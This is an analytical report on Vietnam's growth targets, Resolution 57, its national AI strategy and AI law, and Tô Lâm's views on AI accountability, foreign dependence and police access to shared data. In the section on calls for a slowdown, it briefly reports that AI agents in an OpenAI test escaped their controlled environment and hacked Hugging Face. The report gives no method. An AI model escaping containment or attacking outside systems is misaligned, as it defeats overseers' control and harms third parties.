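Vietnam still has reasons to hurry. Countries usually grow more slowly as they become richer and older, and the Political Report acknowledges that Vietnam is ageing faster than forecast. Five years of 10 per cent growth would reduce the rate needed over the following fifteen to about 5 per cent. The high-income threshold is also a low standard for a "developed" country. But these reasons would not justify reaching 10 per cent through wasteful construction or risky lending.

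### Could technology supply it?

The economy grew by 8.02 per cent in 2025, just above the target. If the figure is right, this was a real success, since the International Monetary Fund was still forecasting about 6.5 per cent in October. The narrow margin is grounds for some suspicion because the statisticians work for the government that set the target, but it does not prove manipulation.

Public investment, fast credit growth and strong exports are more likely to have caused the result than AI or Resolution 57. The Political Report acknowledges that science, technology and innovation have not yet become the main driver of development.

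To meet the target for 2026 to 2030, total factor productivity would have to add nearly twice as much to Vietnam's annual growth as it did from 2021 to 2025. Growth averaged 6.2 per cent in that earlier period, and productivity contributed 47 per cent of it, or about 2.9 percentage points a year. The target is 10 per cent growth with 55 per cent of it from productivity, or 5.5 points a year.

Investment figures support the same conclusion. Vietnam needed 6.4 units of investment for each extra unit of output, according to the Political Report. The Congress wants investment to rise to about 40 per cent of GDP, which at that ratio would produce growth of only 6.3 per cent. The pandemic probably made the ratio look worse than usual. Investment averaged 33 per cent of GDP, according to an annex to the report (Communist Party of Vietnam, 2026), and dividing that by average growth gives a ratio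 of about 5.3. Even at that ratio, the planned investment would produce growth of about 7.5 per cent. Technology or better management would have to supply the rest of the targeted growth.

Việt Nam News' *AI and Việt Nam's growth challenge* (2026) reports on three scenarios modelled by Trần Thọ Đạt, a former president of the National Economics University, and his team. They estimate that AI could add between 0.72 and 2.05 percentage points to annual growth by 2030, depending on how quickly and how well Vietnam adopts it. The highest estimate would be enough to lift growth from its 2025 rate to 10 per cent. From the five-year average, however, it would close only about half the gap to 10 per cent, and the lowest estimate would close less than a fifth.

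Nguyễn Đình Trúc, director of the Institute of Vietnam and World Economy, doubts that AI will necessarily raise productivity once its running costs are counted. He points out that AI may make it easier to write a document or prepare a presentation without increasing what the company produces. He thinks the gains come when companies redesign their work around AI, with reliable data and people who can judge its output.

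Hồ Đức Thắng, a National Assembly member, replies that double-digit growth depends on productivity and that no technology is better placed than AI to raise it. He may be right about AI, but that doesn't show the gains will arrive by 2030. On the danger of overheating, VCCI's *New growth model established and economic restructuring enhanced* gives the official position that the government will pursue double-digit growth while controlling inflation and preventing any economic crisis. The government has room to borrow, since public debt was only about 34 per cent of GDP at the end of 2025. But low public debt is less reassuring about banks and property companies, where fast credit growth usually causes damage.

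Tô Lâm accepts part of the economists' criticism. Closing a Central Committee plenum on 24 July 2026, he said that growth did not yet rely enough on productivity and domestic capacity, as Việt Nam News' *Top leader calls for stronger action* (2026) reports. The plenum nevertheless kept the 2026 growth target of at least 10 per cent. The full-year result is not yet known.

### From completed tasks to working products

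On 1 July 2026, the leadership reviewed the first eighteen months of Resolution 57, which was going well by the usual administrative measures. Việt Nam News' *Politburo sets six priorities for implementing Resolution No. 57* (2026) reports that the steering committee had assigned 1,937 tasks. Agencies had completed 84.8 per cent of the 1,469 tasks with deadlines, and only 56 were overdue. The state had issued more than 400 legal documents, including 30 laws, and 5G networks reached 91.9 per cent of the population.

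Tô Lâm said that results did not yet match the political commitment and resources provided, according to Việt Nam News' *Top leader demands concrete output under Resolution 57* (2026). He told the conference that a task should count as complete only when it produced concrete products and value, with verifiable data and measurable benefits for users.

He also listed the disbursement of funds among the persistent bottlenecks. According to Vietnam News Agency's *Resolution 57*, the steering committee's one-year review had reported that science and technology was allocated 3 per cent of state spending. This allocation met the target, but research institutes can't use the money to hire staff until it is released.

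The new standard is a clear improvement. An agency can complete a task by issuing a circular or opening a website that nobody uses, so a completion rate of 84.8 per cent is weak evidence that Vietnam has become better at technology. The new standard will be hard to apply, though, because useful research often takes years to produce anything a user could measure. It also gives officials another reason to prefer safe projects to the "core technologies" that Tô Lâm wants.

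On 4 June 2026, Tô Lâm chaired a session on a project to renew Vietnam's development model through science, technology, innovation and digital transformation. He wanted the state to share risks with businesses and speed up the use of AI, and he directed that the project go to the Politburo and then the Central Committee, according to Việt Nam News' *Party chief calls for building national capacity for innovation, adaptation* (2026).

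The resolution came out on 28 July, less than eight weeks later. Unlike the Congress resolution, it names AI as a main growth driver in its own right. Vietnam is to lay the foundations of the new model by 2030, complete most of the transition by 2035 and establish the whole model by 2045. People's Army Newspaper's *Party resolution sets road map for renewing national development model* reports that the Politburo added 51 key tasks and 40 major targets. The resolution has given officials more assignments, but it is too early to say what else it has achieved.

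A month later, on 28 August, the prime minister approved a national AI strategy. These are its main targets, from Việt Nam News' *National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence announced* (2026):

- by 2030, a place in the top three in Southeast Asia for AI research and development;
- by 2030, about $5 billion in exports of AI products, services and solutions;
- by 2030, weekly use of AI at work by every official and public employee;
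- by 2045, a place in the top ten in Asia for AI research, development and mastery;
- an "AI economy" of about 6 per cent of GDP, with no date attached.

The last target is probably also for 2030, since the official presenting the strategy gave it alongside the export figure. If so, and if Vietnam meets its income target, the AI economy would be worth more than $50 billion. Exports would be about a tenth of that, so nearly all the activity would have to come from domestic use, and the total would depend heavily on what statisticians count. By comparison, Vietnam exported about $132 billion of hardware and electronics in 2024.

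Weekly use of AI by every official is easy to count, but it is a very poor measure of value. An employee who asks a chatbot to polish a memo once a week would meet the target. The government adopted this target eight weeks after Tô Lâm asked for measurable benefits to users, and it rewards the kind of use that Trúc warns may not raise productivity.

### How much was new?

Much of this programme predates Tô Lâm. *Responsive Centralism* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2025), by two legal scholars at a state research academy in Hanoi, traces it to the Politburo's 2019 resolution on the Fourth Industrial Revolution and the government's National Digital Transformation Programme of 2020. The 2020 programme aimed for a top-50 e-government ranking and a digital economy worth 20 per cent of GDP, both by 2025. Vietnam was 71st in 2024, so Resolution 57 effectively gave the country five more years to reach the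 same ranking.

Other targets have a similar history. The government's first AI strategy, in January 2021, aimed to put Vietnam in the top four in Southeast Asia by 2030, and Resolution 57 raised the goal to the top three. In 2012 the Party had called for total spending on science and technology to exceed 2 per cent of GDP by 2020. That measure is somewhat broader than research and development spending, but Vietnam still fell far short of the target.

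Officials were already under pressure before Resolution 57. The government began ranking provinces on digital transformation in 2020, and Nguyen and Nguyen report that the scores affect officials' careers. They also note that Vietnam rose 15 places in the UN ranking between 2020 and 2024, before the resolution, and that private companies were adopting digital technology before the state got involved.

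In January 2025, Tô Lâm called Resolution 57 a "resolution to implement other resolutions" that did not replace the earlier ones, according to Da Nang Today's *Resolution No. 57-NQ/TW to create a breakthrough for sci-tech, innovation* (2025).

Tô Lâm mainly changed the level of authority behind the programme and the speed of lawmaking. The prime minister had chaired the national committee on digital transformation since 2021. Tô Lâm set a Party committee above it and led it himself, so a ministry that ignored the programme was now defying the most powerful person in the country. Thirty laws in eighteen months is fast, and without his pressure the National Assembly would probably have passed its separate pilot resolution of February 2025 later. The evidence that these changes affected the economy is much weaker. Digital services were already growing quickly, and the 2025 surge in growth came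 too soon after Resolution 57 for new research or AI products to explain much of it.

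## What he says about AI's risks, human control and foreign dependence

In June 2026, while pressing ministries for results from AI, Tô Lâm also set limits on how they should use it. His concerns are mostly about running the state. He wants officials to stay accountable for decisions that software helps them make, and state data to stay safe. He also wants Vietnam to depend less on foreign technology, though he keeps asking foreigners for help with it.

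### Who answers for a decision

At a 25 June meeting on digital transformation in the "political system" (the usual term for the Party, the state and the mass organisations together), Tô Lâm said that AI is a powerful tool for raising productivity but cannot replace human responsibility, authority and decision-making. According to Đại biểu Nhân dân's *Top leader calls for data standardisation, connectivity across political system* (2026), he also wanted effective oversight of AI and "absolute guarantees for national security and data safety".

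The Vietnamese wording is more bureaucratic than the English. In the newspaper Dân trí's summary, AI cannot replace *trách nhiệm* (responsibility) or *thẩm quyền*, a legal word for the powers that go with an office. So "control" here mostly means that officials can't blame a machine for a decision that the law assigns to them. The remark doesn't address whether engineers could stop an AI system that resisted them.

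The rest of the talk fits this reading. He called the accountability of agencies and their leaders part of the weakest link in the programme, and complained that digital projects become slow and superficial when leaders leave them entirely to technical staff.

The principle is sensible but has a well-known weakness. A clerk who receives hundreds of recommendations a day from a program that is usually right will soon approve them without reading them. The clerk still holds the authority and will take the blame, but the program's recommendation has in effect become the decision. Real human oversight takes time and staff, which agencies hope to save by using AI.

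Tô Lâm has made similar points about journalists and teachers. On 16 June he said that AI could not replace journalists' political firmness (*bản lĩnh chính trị*), ability to verify facts or social responsibility, according to Dân trí's *Trí tuệ nhân tạo hỗ trợ rất nhiều* (2026). In practice, political firmness includes loyalty to the Party. In August he said that teachers would remain indispensable but should move from passing on knowledge to shaping how students think and use AI responsibly, according to Việt Nam News' *AI will reshape teachers' role, not replace them* (2026).

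He also wants AI used in politically sensitive work. On 15 June he called for the Party to use data and AI in its ideological work and to improve its strategic forecasting (Le Courrier du Vietnam, *Tô Lâm appelle à moderniser le travail idéologique du Parti*, 2026). Nine days later, he urged the army to speed up its use of AI, big data and simulation and to master dual-use technologies, VOV reported. Human authority may be hardest to preserve in the army, since a commander with seconds to decide has little chance to question an AI system's recommendations.

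### Preparing for artificial general intelligence

On 26 June the press reported Tô Lâm's conclusions on the draft resolution to renew Vietnam's development model. The Party Central Committee's office had issued them after he met with the agencies involved (VOV's *Vietnam to build new development model powered by science and innovation* (2026)). He asked for the resolution to go beyond ordinary digital transformation and prepare for an age of artificial general intelligence, autonomous robots, synthetic biology and quantum computing (Tuổi Trẻ's *Tổng Bí thư, Chủ tịch nước Tô Lâm kết luận* (2026)).

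Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. Synthetic biology is the design of new or altered organisms. Quantum computers use quantum physics to solve certain problems that would take ordinary computers impossibly long.

A large quantum computer could break much of the encryption that now protects government databases, so the state would need to replace that encryption before such a machine exists. Synthetic biology requires laboratory safety and checks on who can order dangerous genetic material. Robots threaten the assembly jobs behind many of Vietnam's exports, which makes retraining more urgent.

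AGI is the hardest to prepare for, partly because it would make Tô Lâm's principle about human authority harder to uphold. If a system could analyse policy better and faster than a whole ministry, a minister would need very good reasons to overrule it. A minister who always agreed with it would only be giving formal approval, so machines could end up making the decisions even though people kept the legal authority.

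His instruction shows that he takes AGI seriously enough to want the Party to plan for it. But it is weak evidence that he fears AGI, because he gave the instruction for a resolution on the country's development.

### Security and speed at the same time

In effect, Tô Lâm tells officials not to sacrifice security for development, but also not to let fear of risk slow innovation. The "absolute guarantees" of 25 June concern security, while his promises to share risks with businesses and to protect officials whose approved experiments fail address the fear of risk.

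His one practical idea for reducing the conflict is to design security into databases and platforms from the outset instead of adding it after deployment. He gave agencies this instruction at the June meeting, where ministries were also told to classify their systems by security level and tighten control over access. Planning for security early is good engineering practice because it is usually cheaper than repairing a system that thousands of people already use.

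The rule doesn't remove the conflict. Suppose a hospital wants to share patient records with a company building a diagnostic tool. More records would probably make the tool more accurate, but each copy is another that someone could steal. Under the rule, the hospital should neither refuse to share because some risk remains nor share immediately just to avoid delay, but the rule doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable.

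Performance reviews may make officials more cautious. In July, Tô Lâm again stressed cybersecurity and data security, and also demanded that the Party assess officials every quarter, Tuổi Trẻ reported. A quarterly review is more likely to catch a leak than a failure to build a useful tool.

The National Assembly passed the Law on Artificial Intelligence on 10 December 2025, and it took effect in March 2026. The law settles some questions that the rule leaves open. It classifies AI systems as high, medium or low risk and sets the heaviest duties for high-risk systems. Companies can test new systems under controlled, supervised conditions. People must remain able to oversee AI systems and intervene in what they do. If a high-risk system causes harm even though everyone followed the rules, the organisation using it must compensate the victim and may then seek repayment from the supplier.

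A government decision in force since 15 August lists 46 high-risk AI systems, according to Pháp Luật Việt Nam's *Công bố danh mục 46 hệ thống AI rủi ro cao* (2026). They fall into six fields: education, ethnic and religious affairs, health, banking, legal proceedings and transport (VOV's *Ban hành danh mục hệ thống AI rủi ro cao* (2026)). The decision also sets operating principles and a timetable for compliance.

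In the hospital example, the law requires that a doctor be able to overrule the tool. If the tool is on the list, the law also specifies who pays the patient when it fails. The hospital still has to judge how many records to share.

The law also exempts AI used solely for defence, security or cryptography, so its requirement for human oversight doesn't cover the systems that could do some of the gravest harm.

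Responsibility inside the government is also less settled than Tô Lâm's principle suggests. Dân trí's August commentary *AI tham gia "soạn luật"* (2026) argues that as AI takes a larger part in drafting legal texts, a general principle is no longer enough to determine who is responsible. The official who signs a decree may be accountable for it, but so might the drafter who trusted a faulty summary or the agency that bought the software. The state is issuing hundreds of legal documents to carry out Resolution 57, so officials must be strongly tempted to let AI write the first drafts.

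Ministers have had to fill in some details. In November the science minister, Vũ Hải Quân, said officials must never put confidential data on AI platforms that fail to meet requirements (Tạ, 2026, *Cán bộ, công chức sử dụng AI phải tuân thủ nghiêm*). The ban matters more because the national AI strategy sets a target for every official to use AI at work each week. An official with no approved tool can meet the target only by using an outside one and keeping confidential files out of it.

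### The ministry's reply to calls for a slowdown

In September 2026, Vietnam's Ministry of Science and Technology had to respond to a larger worry that AI companies were moving too fast to keep their systems safe. In July, OpenAI, an American AI company, had disclosed that AI agents in one of its tests had escaped their controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of its rival Anthropic, called for companies to improve their models more slowly, to allow time for adding safeguards and for outside evaluators to check the models. Four days later the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, proposed working with countries such as Canada and Britain on evaluation and early warning.

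Asked for Vietnam's view, the science ministry's research institute replied in writing on 30 September. It accepted that advanced AI brings significant new risks but said that one incident could not show that AI in general had "spiraled out of human control", according to Việt Nam News' *Science ministry responds to global call to slow AI development* (2026). The institute read the foreign statements as agreeing that people should keep using AI while improving safety in proportion to the risks. It said Vietnam was already doing this through its AI law and national ethics framework.

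The institute is right that one escape doesn't prove a general loss of control. But its summary leaves out the most important part of Amodei's message, which was to slow down. A government can support better safety rules and still oppose a slower pace, and the reply takes no clear position on pace.

The institute also stressed that legal liability does not pass to the machine, however autonomous it becomes. This helps victims seek compensation and gives companies a reason to be careful, but it would not by itself have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Preventing such an incident requires secure test environments and people who can detect an intrusion quickly. Vietnam needs those people even if every frontier model is trained abroad.

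All of this is the ministry's position. It fits Tô Lâm's remarks about human responsibility, but it doesn't show what he thinks of a slowdown.

### Dependence on foreign technology

In his address to the United Nations on 22 September 2026, Tô Lâm said that technology does not automatically bring fairness. He said it should narrow gaps and widen opportunities without creating new forms of dependence or new sources of conflict, as Đỗ (2026) reports in *Từ phát biểu của Tổng Bí thư, Chủ tịch nước Tô Lâm*. He also named new technological risks alongside climate change and pandemics, and complained of growing barriers to trade, investment and technology, according to the translation in Báo ảnh Việt Nam's *Top Leader's Address at High-level General Debate of UNGA 81* (2026).

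This is more cautious than his October 2024 claim that AI lets poorer countries leap ahead. A country might adopt AI quickly and still send most of the profit abroad, as Vietnam has done with smartphones. It might also lose access to the technology. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped how many advanced AI chips Vietnam and many other countries could import. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply, but Vietnam had no say in either decision.

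His answer is "technological mastery" (*làm chủ công nghệ*). He spoke about it in Shenzhen on 17 November, the day before he addressed investors at the APEC summit there. His audience was a forum linking Vietnam with the Greater Bay Area (Hong Kong, Macao and nearby cities in Guangdong province). He said that Vietnam's ability to master technology, its labour productivity and the quality of its workforce must rise to match its ambitions.

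Khánh Nguyên (2026), in *Tổng Bí thư, Chủ tịch nước Tô Lâm*, lists five proposals from the speech:

- develop the ability to research, create and master strategic technologies together;
- put training and the development of talent at the centre of cooperation;
- tie innovation to industry, with companies in the lead;
- provide a transparent and stable environment that benefits both sides;
- judge the work by practical results.

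Joint research would start with AI, semiconductors, robots and autonomous systems. He wanted the partners to test AI and robots in real settings such as factories, hospitals and cities, and to combine chip training with design, trial production, packaging and testing. Each programme was to specify what each partner contributes, who owns the results and how the partners may use them.

The ownership clause is the most useful part, because a contract that gives Vietnamese partners rights to the results could avoid a repeat of what happened in electronics. But Vietnam may struggle to get such terms, because a Chinese company with a better product and other places to invest has little reason to give away its most valuable knowledge.

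Tô Lâm has also sought American help. On 5 June he received Eric Schmidt, the former chairman and chief executive of Google, with a group of AI experts. According to Việt Nam News' *Top leader seeks global support for Việt Nam's AI ecosystem development* (2026), he asked them to keep helping Vietnam shape its vision, policies and AI ecosystem, and to connect it with investors, companies and research institutes. Schmidt offered his contacts and described joint projects on a national model called Tapestry, data for physical production and AI in schools.

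Asking for help now is consistent with wanting to need less of it later. South Korea and Taiwan learned a great deal from foreign companies before competing with them. Vietnam is working with both Americans and Chinese, so it avoids relying on either alone. Asking for policy advice is riskier than buying equipment, because advisers with business interests may favour the systems they know or invest in. A fair test of "mastery" would be whether Vietnamese engineers could keep these projects running, or replace the foreign parts, if the partners left.

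Party writers frame the issue as one of sovereignty. *Chủ quyền trí tuệ nhân tạo quốc gia* ("National AI sovereignty"), an article on the draft documents for the 14th Congress, defines data sovereignty as the principle that a nation's data is subject to that nation's laws, especially on where companies may store and process it. It argues that data sovereignty is no longer enough, and that for national security Vietnam must move from using AI to mastering it and making its own decisions about it.

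That distinction is reasonable, because servers in Hanoi may hold Vietnamese data and still run a foreign model that its owner can change or withdraw. But full independence would be very expensive, since training a leading model takes vast computing power. Vietnam would probably get more security for its money from openly available models that it can run itself and from backup suppliers for essential services.

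### Shared databases and the police

Data sovereignty protects Vietnamese people's data from foreign governments, but it also makes the data easier for the Vietnamese government to access. The Ministry of Public Security, which Tô Lâm led until 2024, runs the National Data Centre, and he wants every ministry to connect to it. Under him, the ministry also drafted the 2018 Cybersecurity Law, which requires certain companies to store user data in Vietnam and give police information about users on request.

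Later rules go further. The Data Law, in force since July 2025, requires organisations to hand over data without the consent of the people concerned in several situations, including a threat to national security that is not serious enough to justify a state of emergency. In *Vietnam: Repeal Harmful Internet Laws* (2024), Human Rights Watch criticised a decree that requires social media users to verify their accounts with a phone number or identity number. It argued that the decree gives police another way to suppress dissent, because they treat criticism of the Party as a national security matter.

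The same reasoning applies to shared databases. Separate, incompatible records inconvenience citizens, but they also slow the work of assembling a full picture of someone's life. Linking the records removes that obstacle, and AI could search them far faster than officers can. An agency could, for example, combine travel, address and phone records in minutes to find everyone who had met a certain activist.

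The government also has a strong case for linking them, since the new two-tier administration depends on shared data. Tô Lâm told the June meeting that data must be accurate, complete and up to date, and should benefit citizens and businesses as well as agencies. He ordered ministries to prevent leaks, misuse and illegal trading of personal data.

In September 2025, criminal hackers attacked Vietnam's National Credit Information Centre and claimed to have taken more than 160 million records. The attack supports Tô Lâm's demand for better security, but it also shows how much a thief can gain from a single central database.

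His safeguards protect mainly against outsiders and dishonest employees. They would do much less to stop an officer who has permission to search the records from doing so for a political purpose. Vietnam could reduce that danger by requiring a warrant from an independent judge, keeping logs that people outside the police can inspect, or letting citizens find out who has looked at their records. The personal data law that took effect in January 2026 gives people rights over their data, but the Ministry of Public Security is its main enforcer.
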